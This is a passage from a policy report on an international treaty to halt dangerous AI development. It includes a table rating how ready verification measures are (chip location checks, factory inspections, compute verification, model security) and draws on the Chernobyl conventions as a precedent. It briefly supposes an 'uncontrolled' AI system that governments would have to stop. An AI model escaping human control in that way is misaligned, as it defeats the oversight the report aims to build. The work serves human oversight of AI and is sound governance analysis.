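The draft treaty deals with countries defecting better than any national law could, and it gives each government a reason to use its authority at home. Much of the cost would remain, because investors and chipmakers would still lose the growth they had paid for. The treaty also does nothing about the delay before the two main rivals sign.

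### What governments could build before they agree

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis argued in July 2025 that governments should consider building the ability to halt dangerous AI before they decide to use it. This makes sense because the technical work takes time and much of it doesn't require anyone to stop yet. Their list of technical measures also helps to show which parts of a treaty countries could enforce now and which would rest mostly on trust:

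| What a treaty would require | What officials would need | How ready it seems |
|---|---|---|
| Chips stay in known places | Sales records, location checks, inspections | Mostly ready for new chips; poor for chips already smuggled |
| No new secret chip supply | Inspectors at chip factories and makers of chipmaking machines | Feasible, since so few companies are involved |
| No training above the limit | Proof of what chips are computing, without exposing trade secrets | Weak |
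| No theft of dangerous models | Strong security for model files | Uncertain against a hostile state |
| No banned research | Interviews with researchers, protection for whistleblowers | Possible, but easy to evade |

The readiness ratings are rough judgments based on the evidence in earlier sections. Based on these ratings, chip records and inspections of chip factories seem like the place to start, since they would be useful even without a treaty. The Chip Security Act would provide some of the location checks. Operating licenses could later make an agreed limit easier to enforce, but governments would first have to agree on who would hold the licensing keys.

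In March 2026, Chatham House, a policy institute in London, published a paper on diplomatic agreements that governments prepare before a crisis. Preparation mainly reduces delay, because officials who had already agreed on what counts as an emergency, whom to call and how long a first shutdown would last could spend the emergency checking the evidence. They could also settle who would pay for the losses before anyone knew which country's AI would fail.

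The response to Chernobyl is an encouraging example of how quickly governments can agree on treaties after an accident. The reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days. Exactly five months after the explosion, governments adopted two conventions, one on warning other countries of a nuclear accident and one on helping them respond. They could move that fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in the two years before the accident. Governments had largely ignored the guidelines, but much of the drafting was already done when they decided they wanted a treaty.

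Those conventions required much less than an AI shutdown would. A government has to report an accident that could affect its neighbors, but it doesn't have to close a reactor. Countries also gained no advantage over their rivals by refusing to sign. A draft AI convention could begin with similar duties to warn and help, building on the hotline that the United States and China agreed to in September. It could then require each government to stop an uncontrolled system on its own territory. That duty would be much easier to accept than a halt to frontier training.
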